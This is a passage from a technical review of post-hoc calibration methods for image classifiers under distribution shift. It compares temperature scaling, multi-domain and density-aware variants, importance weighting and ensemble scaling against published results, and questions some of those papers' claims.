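The paper states that the noisy fit was better for every architecture, but its own results contradict this. Across the 55 combinations of network and calibrator it tested (including IROvA-TS, which the table omits), ECE fell in 51 and rose in four: TS on the ImageNet ResNet-50, TS and ETS on the ImageNet VGG19, and IRM on Xception. The rise on ResNet-50 was negligible. On VGG19, the ECE of TS more than doubled, to well above the uncalibrated network's ECE (0.057), and NLL and Brier score also became worse than without a calibrator. VGG19 was already fairly well calibrated on these images, so a temperature suited to the very hard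 pool probably lowered its confidence too far.

These ECEs pool all strengths of each perturbation, which may favour the noisy fit, because a compromise temperature tends to err in opposite directions on clean images and on the hardest ones, and pooling can cancel these errors. NLL and the Brier score are more reliable here. Both improved with the noisy fit on the CIFAR-10 VGG19, where the Brier score after TS fell from 0.603 to 0.565. On ImageNet, the noisy fit changed the NLL after TS by at most 0.06 on any network, and made it worse on VGG19.

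IROvA's large gains on ImageNet came from a very poor starting point. On ResNet-50, fitting it on the noisy pool cut its NLL from 7.97 to 2.93 and its Brier score from 0.692 to 0.643. Ordinary TS, fitted on clean images, had an NLL of 2.65 and a Brier score of 0.644. The noisy pool gives each class ten times as many positive examples, many with low scores, so IROvA's curves should return exact zeros far less often, which probably explains much of the improvement.

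Tomani and colleagues also tested a real shift rather than a synthetic one, using ObjectNet's 50,000 photographs of objects from varied viewpoints, at varied rotations and against new backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 are also in ImageNet. On those, fitting on noisy images lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 with every calibrator they tried. This is encouraging because pixel noise is very different from a new viewpoint. But the result covers only one network, and ObjectNet is hard for networks trained on ImageNet, so almost any method that lowered confidence would have helped. On the other 200 classes, for which the network has no correct label to choose, fitting on noisy images also gave much lower confidence.

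### The price on clean images

Fitting TS or ETS on noisy copies of ImageNet images left the network about as badly calibrated on clean images as it was without a calibrator. IROvA kept most of its calibration quality on clean images, and IRM did only slightly worse.

The earlier two-class network, with logit gaps of 4, 3 and 2.5, shows how this happens. Fitting one temperature to equal numbers of clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images gives T = 3.04. The errors are again confidence minus accuracy.

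| Images | Accuracy | Error without TS | Error with T from clean images (1.82) | Error with T from the pool (3.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | +0.082 | 0 | −0.112 |
| Mild corruption | 0.70 | +0.253 | +0.139 | +0.028 |
| Severe corruption | 0.55 | +0.374 | +0.248 | +0.145 |

The pooled temperature reduces the calibration error on corrupted images but makes the network more underconfident on clean images than it was originally overconfident. An isotonic curve fitted to the same pool could match all three accuracies, because the three gaps differ.

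Tomani and colleagues explain their results in this way. They suggest that TS and ETS have too few parameters to be calibrated at every strength of corruption, and that preserving the order of the classes limits them further. One of their own results counts against this explanation. IROvA-TS fits a whole curve for each class and may reorder the classes, yet after a noisy fit it did as badly on clean images as TS. (Their guidelines nevertheless recommend it to people who care particularly about clean data.)

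*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* allows a more direct test. The paper makes six versions of the calibration set, one clean and five pixelated with increasing severity, and compares two ways of using them:

- **Surrogate temperature scaling (STS)** fits one temperature to all six versions together.
- **Surrogate adaptive calibration (SAC)** fits one temperature to each version. It then measures the network's average confidence on a batch of unlabelled test images, and uses the temperature from the version with the closest average.

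The test corruptions did not include pixelation. Compared with TS fitted on clean images, STS did better on strong corruptions and worse on mild ones. SAC did better than STS on strong corruptions and stayed calibrated on mild ones. A batch of 100 images was enough to choose the temperature.

A single temperature can calibrate a whole batch well if it is the right one for that batch. SAC stores six temperatures, but its main addition is an estimate of how hard the current images are. Isotonic regression can only estimate difficulty from each image's own scores, which fails when clean and corrupted images produce the same scores.

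SAC relies on average confidence falling as images get harder. It failed on Office-Home, which contains images of 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. Over 12 changes of style, its average ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.140 without a calibrator, while STS lowered it to 0.125.

### Multi-domain temperature scaling

Some practitioners already have labelled data from several conditions, such as different hospitals or cameras. Yu and colleagues call each condition a domain. Their method, multi-domain temperature scaling, uses the differences between domains instead of averaging over them:

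1. Fit a separate temperature on the labelled images from each domain.
2. Run every calibration image through the network and store its features, the signals in the layer just before the logits.
3. Pair each image's features with the temperature of its domain, and fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new image, predict a temperature from its features and divide its logits by it.

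A new image doesn't need a domain label. The features can show that an image is noisy even if its logits look like those of a clean one. More complicated regressions, including kernel and nearest-neighbour methods, brought no significant gain. A linear regression can predict a zero or negative temperature, so a practical version should set a lower limit above zero.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a 200-class subset of ImageNet-C. They fitted it on clean images and all 15 corruptions at severities 1 and 5, 31 domains in total, and tested it on severities 2 to 4. The TS column shows results for a single temperature fitted to all 31 domains together. Each number is the average of the per-domain ECEs.

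| Network | No calibrator | TS | Multi-domain TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.87% | 5.70% | 4.55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.54% | 4.87% | 4.05% |
| BiT-M | 6.32% | 6.50% | 4.30% |
| ViT-Base | 4.09% | 4.01% | 3.86% |

The multi-domain method had the lowest error on all four networks, though by very little on ViT-Base. The test is fairly easy because the corruption types are the same as those used for fitting, the new severities lie between those used for fitting, and many of the test images are other copies of the same photographs.

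In a harder test, Yu and colleagues fitted on clean images and severities 1 to 4 and tested on severity 5:

| Network | No calibrator | TS | Multi-domain TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.45% | 7.97% | 5.89% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.37% | 10.45% | 8.31% |
| BiT-M | 9.05% | 11.01% | 7.71% |
| ViT-Base | 7.02% | 7.33% | 6.16% |

The pooled temperature now worsened calibration on three of the four networks, even though most of the data used to fit it were corrupted. Multi-domain TS still improved calibration on three networks, but left EfficientNet-B1 worse calibrated than it was without a calibrator. Yu and colleagues suggest that this network's special training, which included adversarially altered images, made it unusually robust at high severity. It may also have been underconfident on the milder images, in which case the fit would have raised its confidence.

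Using a more flexible calibrator was not enough to achieve the same result. Isotonic regression fitted on the pooled 31 domains had an ECE of 5.23% on ResNet-50 at severities 2 to 4, and 6.79% on BiT-M, slightly worse than pooled TS. Multi-domain TS did better than isotonic regression on all four networks. This again suggests that the calibrator needs information about the condition of the image, which it can get from the features but largely not from the output probabilities.

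Pooling domains before measuring ECE can make the better calibration method look worse. On new images from the 31 fitted domains, BiT-M's per-domain ECE was 6.93% without a calibrator and 3.86% with multi-domain TS. With all the domains pooled, ECE rose from 0.90% without a calibrator to 1.18% with multi-domain TS.

The method also worked on non-synthetic changes. Yu and colleagues fitted it on microscope images of cells from four laboratory experiments and tested it on images from 14 others. A ResNet-50's ECE was 26.2% without a calibrator, 13.8% with pooled TS and 5.3% with multi-domain TS.

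A theorem in the same paper gives conditions for success. It bounds the error on a new domain by the sum of four terms:

- the error of the fitted correction on the known domains;
- the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of known domains;
- the error that remains even for the best single correction for both that mixture and the new domain;
- a sampling error, which shrinks with more data.

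Severity 3 is close to a mixture of severities 1 and 5, but no mixture of milder images can produce severity 5. The bound can't guarantee in advance that a correction will work, because its third term depends on labels from the new domain.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes later methods that also learn a temperature for each input, using augmented images or known domains.

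### Importance weighting with unlabelled images

Sometimes the new images are available but nobody has labelled them. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use such images to decide how much each clean calibration image should count. They train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell clean images from new ones. If it has seen equal numbers of both and gives image x a probability g(x) of being clean, the weight of that image is

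$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)}$$

where p and q are the densities of the clean and the new images. A clean image with g = 0.2 looks like a new one and gets a weight of 4, while one with g = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25. TS then minimises the weighted squared error on the clean images. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies weights of this kind to Platt scaling as well.

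The method assumes covariate shift, which corruption roughly satisfies. It also assumes that the weights have an upper limit U, so every kind of new image must already occur among the clean ones with reasonable frequency. Park and colleagues prove an error bound that multiplies the discriminator's error by (1 + U)⁴, which is 14,641 for U = 10.

Severe corruption removes this overlap. Heavy noise is easy to detect, so a good discriminator gives every clean image a g close to 1 and therefore a weight close to zero. The remaining differences between the weights are mostly estimation error. If they are small, weighting has almost no effect, and if they are large, a few arbitrary images determine the temperature.

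Park and colleagues try to restore the overlap by training an extra layer whose features look alike for clean and new images, and then computing the weights from those features. Their results on digits show both the promise and the instability of the method:

| Shift | No calibrator | TS | TS with weights | TS with weights and aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST (both handwritten) | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
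| MNIST to SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |

Weighting worked very well between the two handwritten sets, but on house numbers its error was more than double that of TS. Aligning the features brought the average error on house numbers below that of TS, but the standard deviation over ten runs was 5.6 percentage points. Few MNIST digits resemble house numbers, and the estimated weights of those few varied greatly between runs. Alignment also requires training new layers for each new condition, which takes longer than fitting a single temperature.

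Tests on larger images were less favourable to the weighting methods. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* reports results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes. The network had an ECE of 22.3% without a calibrator and 16.1% with ordinary TS. The ECE rose to 38.8% with the method of Park and colleagues and to 52.2% with TransCal, a related method that weights the calibration error itself. With SAC, it was 10.7%. On corrupted images, the two weighting methods improved calibration only for the ImageNet network, and only at higher severities. The paper attributes this to poor weight estimates caused by the large difference between clean and corrupted images.

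The principle is sound where the data overlap. Afrin and Shihab found that estimated weights had no effect on real changes of task, but they also created an artificial shift between overlapping datasets. In that test, estimated weights lowered the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as the 0.257 with the exact weights.

### What each option requires

The options differ mainly in what a practitioner must know about the coming shift. (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes another, which adds images unrelated to the task.)

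| Option | Data needed | What must be known about the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on noisy copies | Clean labelled images | Roughly how often images of each difficulty will occur |
| SAC | The same, plus about 100 unlabelled new images | That the batch comes from one condition, and that harder images lower average confidence |
| Multi-domain TS | Labelled images from several conditions | That the new condition resembles these or a mixture of them |
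| Importance weighting | Clean labelled images and many unlabelled new ones | That images like the new ones already occur among the clean ones |
| Fit on the new condition | Labelled images from that condition | That the condition will last |

When the calibration pool is made of noisy copies, the user can choose the mix of noise levels. Someone who expects mostly clean images can include more clean copies, which reduces both the harm to calibration on clean data and the benefit on corrupted data. If predicted labels must not change, IRM is a reasonable calibrator to try on such a pool, because its calibration on clean images worsened less than that of TS and ETS.

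Even a few labels from the new condition help. Luo and colleagues use the same rule as expectation consistency, so they need labels only to estimate the accuracy. With 100 labelled images, the standard error of that estimate is at most 0.05. In Afrin and Shihab's language-model tests, a temperature fitted on 16 examples from the new task worsened the Brier score in 9% of transfers, compared with 17% for a single temperature fitted on all the other tasks together.

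## Corrections that change with the input, and deep ensembles

Multi-domain temperature scaling adapts the temperature to each image, but it needs labelled images from several conditions. Several other methods also adapt the temperature but need only clean labelled images. Most of them, like TS, divide all the logits of an image by one positive number, so they preserve accuracy. Some compute that number from the network's outputs alone, and others also use signals from inside the network.

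### Predicting a temperature for each image

Parameterised temperature scaling replaces the fixed temperature with a small neural network. In the version that Tomani and colleagues tested in 2023, this network takes the outputs for an image's ten most probable classes, passes them through two layers of five units each, and returns a temperature. It has about 90 parameters, fitted on the clean calibration set in 100,000 optimisation steps. Running it on a new image takes almost no computation.

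On corrupted images, averaged over all severities, the more flexible method had a lower ECE than ordinary TS on four of the twelve networks and a higher ECE on the other eight. The largest decrease was on a CIFAR-100 VGG16 (from 11.5% to 9.8%), and the largest increase was on an ImageNet ResNet-152 (from 4.5% to 7.3%). One would expect this from a more flexible method that still uses only the network's outputs.

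Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, use the network's features as well. Their method has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the features of an image into a short code. The encoder belongs to a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct its input from such a code.
2. During training, the autoencoder also learns one normal distribution per class and pulls the codes of each class towards it.
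3. For a new image, the method computes the log-likelihood of the code under each class's distribution. An image unlike the calibration images should score low on all of them.
4. A small network turns these K numbers into a temperature.

The autoencoder and the small network train together on held-out clean images. Their loss is the sum of the autoencoder's own loss and the NLL of the scaled predictions. Training takes less than a minute on one GPU for most datasets. The table gives the average ECE on corrupted images for networks trained in the usual way.

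| Test set and network | No calibrator | TS | Adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 15.7% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-50 | 18.5% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 18.6% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-50 | 24.3% | 11.8% | 11.7% |

Adaptive scaling had the lower error in every row of the table, and also on four networks trained to minimise the Brier score. But the gains were small, and the largest in the table, 1.9 percentage points, was only about as large as the standard deviation between training runs. Joy and colleagues show results by severity only in graphs, and the motion blur graph shows error still rising with severity.

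Adaptive scaling has a clearer benefit in ranking images by confidence. Joy and colleagues measured accuracy as a system rejected its least confident predictions. With a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was 79.8% without a calibrator, 79.6% with TS and 81.3% with adaptive scaling.

### Density-aware calibration

Density-aware calibration (DAC), which Tomani and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures directly how unusual an image is. It compares the image's features with those of the training images, at several depths in the network:

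1. Choose a set of layers, usually the last layer of each block of the network. Run the training images through the network and store their features at these layers, averaged over image positions and scaled to length one.
2. For a new image, compute the distance from its features to every stored example at each layer. Keep the distance to the k-th nearest one, and call it s_l for layer l.
3. Combine these distances into a temperature:

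$$S(x)=w_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\,s_l(x),\qquad w_l\ge 0$$

4. Divide the logits by S(x), and pass the result to TS, ETS, a spline or another calibrator.

The weights minimise the squared error on the clean calibration set. The layer weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would make the network more confident about unusual images. With no layers, only w₀ remains and DAC is ordinary temperature scaling.

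Suppose a clean and a noisy image both produce a logit gap of 4 between two classes, and a single layer has w₀ = 1 and w₁ = 2. If the clean image's distance is 0.4, its temperature is 1.8 and its confidence is 0.90, while a distance of 0.9 gives the noisy image a temperature of 2.8 and a confidence of 0.81.

DAC is fitted only on clean calibration images. It learns from them that predictions on unusual images deserve less confidence, and assumes that the same relation holds at larger distances. An experiment by Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, supports the link between distance and overconfidence. They trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the clean test images by their distance from the training set, measured with features from a different network trained without labels. Confidence fell as the distance grew, but accuracy fell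 faster, so the networks were most overconfident on the most distant images.

Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on twelve networks. Each cell below gives the ECE with DAC, averaged over clean images and all five severities, and in brackets the change in percentage points from the same calibrator without DAC.

| Network | DAC and TS | DAC and ETS | DAC and spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.49% (−0.47) | 4.39% (−0.57) | 4.74% (−1.53) |
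| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 5.66% (−0.59) | 5.66% (−0.64) | 5.69% (−1.88) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 4.59% (−0.62) | 4.59% (−0.62) | 4.42% (−2.18) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10.66% (−0.71) | 8.96% (−1.60) | 9.74% (−0.66) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 6.49% (−5.05) | 6.48% (−5.06) | 7.45% (−3.31) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 8.77% (−0.03) | 8.40% (−0.36) | 9.15% (−0.58) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 3.48% (−0.99) | 3.34% (−0.67) | 3.63% (−1.93) |
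| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 4.81% (−1.78) | 3.87% (−2.47) | 4.60% (−2.52) |
| ImageNet, Xception | 8.79% (−0.02) | 7.99% (−0.41) | 8.49% (−2.31) |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 4.40% (−2.77) | 3.98% (−2.58) | 3.76% (−2.86) |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-WSL | 7.32% (−0.71) | 5.63% (−2.40) | 3.90% (−2.26) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.80% (−0.43) | 3.34% (−0.38) | 3.56% (−0.37) |

ECE fell in all 36 combinations. On average, DAC removed about 16% of the error left after TS, 21% after ETS and 24% after the spline. With DAC, the spline was nearly as good as ETS on corrupted data. DAC with ETS had the lowest error of the three pairings on nine of the twelve networks, counting one tie with TS, so it looks like the best default.

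DAC improved the proper scores less than it improved ECE. With TS as the second calibrator, it lowered the average Brier score on nine of the twelve networks and left it unchanged to four decimals on the other three, including the two where ECE barely moved. On those networks the fit probably gave the distances almost no weight. NLL rose slightly on three of the twelve. The CIFAR-100 VGG16, where ECE fell most, also had the largest improvement in the Brier score, from 0.678 to 0.655.

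Unlike a fit on noisy copies, DAC does little harm to calibration on clean images. Tomani and colleagues report that ECE on clean data often fell slightly, and when it rose, it usually rose by at most a few tenths of a percentage point. Using more clean calibration data improved calibration on clean images but worsened it at severity 5, which they attribute to overfitting to the clean data.

DAC needs access to the network's hidden layers and training images. For DenseNet-169 on ImageNet, fitting it took about 14 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes for ETS, and processing one image took 37 milliseconds instead of 34. DAC keeps these times down largely by storing only 1% of the training images, about 12,800.

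Tomani and colleagues show the error that remains at severity 5 only in graphs. It should be higher than the averages in the table, since ECE generally rises with severity. They do tabulate how much ECE at severity 5 fell when DAC was added to parameterised temperature scaling, which was 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points on six networks.

### Density in 3D object detection

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to self-driving cars. It calibrates two detectors that find objects in three dimensions, one using cameras and the other using LiDAR (a laser scanner). Each detector represents a candidate object as a vector called a query. The method fits a density model to the queries of correctly detected training objects, instead of storing training examples. At test time, the density model gives a low density to a query unlike those.

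They build this density into three calibrators. For TS, the temperature becomes

$$T(z)=T\,\bigl[1+\gamma\tanh\bigl(s\,d(z)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where d(z) is the density's standardised difference from its average on the calibration data, and s is a fitted number. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the temperature can never leave the range from (1 − γ)T to (1 + γ)T, however strange the query. Platt scaling gets a similar adjustment to both of its parameters. For isotonic regression, they add a multiple of the density to the confidence and fit the curve to this new score.

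Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted every method on clean driving data and tested it on ten corruptions at three severities. Their error measure works like ECE, but compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object. The table shows the calibrators fitted separately for each object class, which worked better than one fit for all classes.

| Calibrator | Camera, without density | Camera, with density | LiDAR, without density | LiDAR, with density |
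|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS | 10.3% | 9.7% | 13.4% | 13.0% |
| Platt scaling | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| Isotonic regression | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

Density helped in every case, but by much less than the choice of calibrator. Without any calibrator the errors were 13.0% and 22.5%. For the camera detector with isotonic regression, corruption raised the error from 3.0% to 7.4%, and density removed only about 0.2 percentage points of the increase. (These are averages over the severities, and Beemelmanns and colleagues do not give the highest severity separately in their main results.)

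The density model also adds a delay that matters in a system that has to react quickly, taking 9 milliseconds for a batch of 300 queries on a data-centre processor. A simpler density model takes 0.6 milliseconds, but the camera detector's error with it was 7.43%, almost the same as the 7.45% with isotonic regression without density.

### Quantile-adaptive temperature scaling

The method of Chakraborty and colleagues from 2026 reports the largest gains on corrupted images, yet uses no information beyond the confidence. It sets the temperature as follows:

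1. Run the network on the clean calibration set and sort the confidences.
2. For any image, find its quantile q, the share of calibration images with a confidence no higher than its own.
3. Set the temperature to

$$T(x)=a\,\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)+b,\qquad a,b>0$$

4. Choose a and b to minimise the NLL on the calibration set.

The least confident predictions get a temperature close to a + b, and the most confident ones get b. As a approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary temperature scaling. It needs only clean labelled images, and each new image requires one extra lookup in the sorted list.

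The table shows the ECE at each severity of CIFAR-100-C with the ViT-B/16 network described earlier, and how much lower it is than with three other calibrators. The last column is for a baseline that Chakraborty and colleagues call AdaTS.

| Severity | Quantile-adaptive scaling | Reduction from TS | Reduction from isotonic regression | Reduction from AdaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.3% | 76% | 52% | 58% |
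| 1 | 3.4% | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 75% | 71% | 75% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 73% | 65% | 73% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 70% | 59% | 70% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 66% | 52% | 66% |

At severity 5, the remaining error ranges from 3.1% for brightness to 20.3% for impulse noise, and is close to 20% for contrast and shot noise. The strongest competitor, feature clipping, limits the size of the network's internal signals and can change the predicted class. Its average ECE at severity 5 was 10.7%, and it did slightly better than quantile-adaptive scaling on glass blur and all three noise types.

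Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the robustness to the use of quantiles, which depend only on the order of the confidences. They argue that corruption largely preserves this order, even though it may change the confidences themselves. This explanation doesn't fit their own algorithm, which ranks each corrupted image among the clean calibration images. If corruption lowers every confidence, every quantile falls, even if the corrupted images keep the same order among themselves.

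That fall is probably why the method works. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1, and a clean image with a two-class logit gap of 4 has the median confidence. Its quantile is 0.5 and its temperature is 2, so its corrected confidence is 0.88. If blur shrinks the gap to 2.5 and the quantile to 0.1, the temperature rises to 2.8 and the corrected confidence falls to 0.71. A fixed temperature of 2 would have given 0.78. But the temperature reaches its maximum, a + b, once an image's confidence is lower than that of every calibration image, and stronger corruption can't raise it further.

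More flexible versions did not help. Replacing the straight line with a line made of ten segments left the clean ECE unchanged at about 2.3% and raised the ECE at severity 5 from 9.9% to 10.6%. The straight line was less able to fit details specific to the clean data.

Other results also suggest that the TS baseline was poorly fitted, which makes the size of the gain over TS doubtful. Chakraborty and colleagues report ECE on clean CIFAR-100 with both equal-width and equal-mass bins. The uncalibrated network scores 10.8% with both, but TS scores 9.4% with one and 6.9% with the other. On a version of the dataset with unequal class sizes, a ResNet-50 with TS scores 19.2% and 11.2%. A change of bins is unlikely to cause gaps this large, so the two sets of results may come from different temperatures. In addition, the method's inventors ran the corrupted-image tests themselves, on only one network.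 The reductions in the table are best read as upper estimates.

### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation runs the network on several altered copies of an image, such as flipped or cropped ones, and averages the outputs. When the predictions for the copies differ, the averaged confidence is lower, which gives a calibrator some information that a single run lacks. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner combined this method with post-hoc calibration in 2023. It takes more computing time, since ten copies need ten runs.

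Chakraborty and colleagues describe their AdaTS baseline as this combination. On clean CIFAR-100 images, its ECE was 5.3%, compared with 9.4% for TS, but this advantage disappeared on corrupted images. At severity 5, its ECE was 29.5%, compared with 29.3% for TS. There is some doubt about which method produced these figures, because Joy and colleagues also called their adaptive scaling method AdaTS. Either way, the figures are weak evidence against test-time augmentation, because they come from a single network and the same questionable comparison.

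### Does the extra signal detect corruption in general?

Unlike methods fitted on noisy copies, those based on distance or density are fitted without any particular corruption, so the fit can't favour the corruptions in the test. Improvements across 18 kinds of image corruption, and on corrupted camera and LiDAR data, suggest that the signal is not specific to one kind. Beemelmanns and colleagues also show that the density of their queries falls steadily as a brightness change becomes stronger.

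The signal improves calibration only if, among images with the same outputs, the network is less accurate on the more distant ones. A change of colour could move an image far from the training data without causing errors, and DAC would then make the network underconfident. Conversely, a corruption could remove the detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog and still leave the features close to those of ordinary dog images. Tomani and colleagues' tables average over all 18 corruptions, so their results can't rule out such failures for particular ones.

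They also tested whether DAC lowers confidence on photographs from the 200 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet lacks. They measured the chance that a random ImageNet image gets a higher confidence than a random image of an unknown class. With TS, DAC raised this from 78.5% to 82.8% on BiT-M, but only from 84.9% to 85.5% on DenseNet-169 and from 77.8% to 77.9% on Xception. DAC had also barely helped Xception with TS on corrupted images. The signal's benefit seems to depend at least as much on the network as on the kind of shift.

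Quantile-adaptive scaling has no such signal. It responds to any corruption that lowers the network's confidence, and to none that leaves the confidence unchanged.

### Why averaging calibrated networks gives underconfidence

A deep ensemble gets its extra information from disagreement between separately trained networks. It might seem natural to calibrate each network first and then average, but this makes the ensemble underconfident. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give the reason. Let p_m(k) be the probability that network m gives to class k, for M networks. For every image,

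$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(k)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_m(k)$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal only if some class is the top choice of every network. If one network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the ensemble's confidence is 0.6, while the members' average is 0.8.

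If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence therefore can't exceed the average accuracy of its members. But an ensemble is meant to be more accurate than its members, and if it is more accurate than their average, it is underconfident by at least the difference.

Disagreement matters even when the networks all choose the same class. For two-class problems, Rahaman and Thiery define a score D that is zero for a calibrated model, and higher for more confident models with the same Brier score. With Y = 1 if the first class is correct and 0 otherwise, and p the probability given to that class,

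$$D(p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\bigr]$$

For an equally weighted average, they show that

$$D(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}D(p_i)-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr]$$

If every member is calibrated, the first term is zero and D is negative whenever any two members differ. The more they differ, the more underconfident the average is.

### Pool first, scale afterwards

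The remedy is to average the networks' probabilities first and then fit one temperature to the result. Rahaman and Thiery compared the two orders on clean CIFAR-100 images, using ResNets trained on the full training set:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Single network after TS | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble without scaling | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
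| Ensemble of networks scaled one by one | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble scaled after pooling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Pooling raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. If the members were perfectly calibrated, the ensemble would therefore be underconfident by at least that much, and disagreement among the members would lower its confidence further. Scaling each network separately gave a higher ECE and NLL than not scaling.

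Rahaman and Thiery also tried applying a single shared temperature before pooling, but choosing it to suit the pooled prediction. This leaves each network slightly overconfident, so that their average is roughly calibrated. It worked as well as scaling after pooling, which is simpler. Either way, the single temperature adds almost no computation to the ensemble and needs very little data. Some of their experiments used as few as 50 images.

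### Does scaling an ensemble help on corrupted images?

Rahaman and Thiery tested their method on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, using networks trained on 1,000 images with Mixup. A single network had an ECE of 6.6%, and the unscaled ensemble had an ECE of 15.1%. Scaling the ensemble after pooling reduced its ECE to 1.7% and its NLL from 1.145 to 1.059. This improvement is a special case because Mixup and pooling both lower confidence. The ensemble was still underconfident on noisy images, so raising its confidence was the right correction.

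Joy and colleagues tested ensembles on all the standard corruptions. Averaged over severities, scaling lowered the ECE of all four:

| Test set and network | Ensemble without scaling | With TS | With adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-50 | 14.0% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 14.8% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
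| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 11.4% | 9.2% |

Each row comes from a single ensemble, so the differences between the two kinds of scaling may be partly chance. Joy and colleagues also note that adaptive scaling can change an ensemble's predictions. Scaling after averaging can't change them, so they must have scaled each network before averaging. That order is normally a mistake because it makes the ensemble underconfident, but this can help on corrupted images, where ensembles tend to be overconfident.

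An unscaled ensemble may be robust partly because it is underconfident on clean images. Scaling after pooling removes this underconfidence with a temperature below 1, which can worsen calibration on corrupted images, as it does for a single underconfident network.

Neither paper tabulates the error of a scaled ensemble at severity 5, where this harm would be greatest. If the fitted temperature is below 1 and the system will often receive corrupted images, leaving the ensemble unscaled may be safer.

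## Natural shifts, pretrained models and other tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary photographs with blur, noise or another artificial corruption. In practice, images may also come from a new hospital scanner or show animals in a new region, and some networks do tasks other than assigning one label to each photograph. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested post-hoc calibration under natural shifts and on degraded satellite images, street scenes and questions about photographs.

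### Eight tasks with natural shift

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports the broadest test of natural shift. The test covers 420 networks trained on eight tasks, with calibrators fitted on images from the original source and tested on images from a different one.

| Dataset | Task | What changes at test time | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Animals | Subtypes within each class | 17 |
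| Entity30 | Animals and objects | Subtypes within each class | 30 |
| iCam | Wildlife photographs | Location | 182 |
| DomainNet | Everyday objects | Photographs become drawings, paintings or clip art | 345 |
| EMBED | Breast density on mammograms | Scanner | 4 |
| CXR | Disease on chest X-rays | Scanner and patients | 2 |
| RETINA | Diabetic eye disease | Camera and patients | 5 |
| CameLyon | Cancer on tissue slides | Staining | 2 |

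In iCam, DomainNet, CXR and RETINA, the class frequencies also change, whereas corrupting an existing test set leaves them the same.

The researchers compared TS, IRM, IROvA-TS and energy-based calibration (EBS), which Kim and Kwon introduced in 2024 for shifted data. EBS gives each image its own temperature, based on log Σₖ exp(z_k), a measure of how large the logits are overall. It also needs images unrelated to the task, so the researchers fitted every calibrator both with and without them to make the comparison fair.

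The study plots its ECE values but doesn't tabulate them, so it gives no exact figures for TS or isotonic regression. Its statistical tests found no significant difference between the calibrators once they had the same kind of calibration data. EBS, which was designed for shift, was not significantly better than TS when both used the same unrelated images. These tests can't rule out small differences, and they treat networks trained on the same dataset as independent evidence. IROvA-TS, the only one of these methods that can change predictions, tended to lower accuracy on both the original and the shifted data.

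### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Adding unrelated images made a much larger difference than the choice of calibrator. The researchers used photographs of textures for all eight tasks, including the medical ones. They labelled each texture image with probability 1/K for each of the K classes and fitted the calibrator on the combined set. For single networks, this significantly improved calibration under shift.

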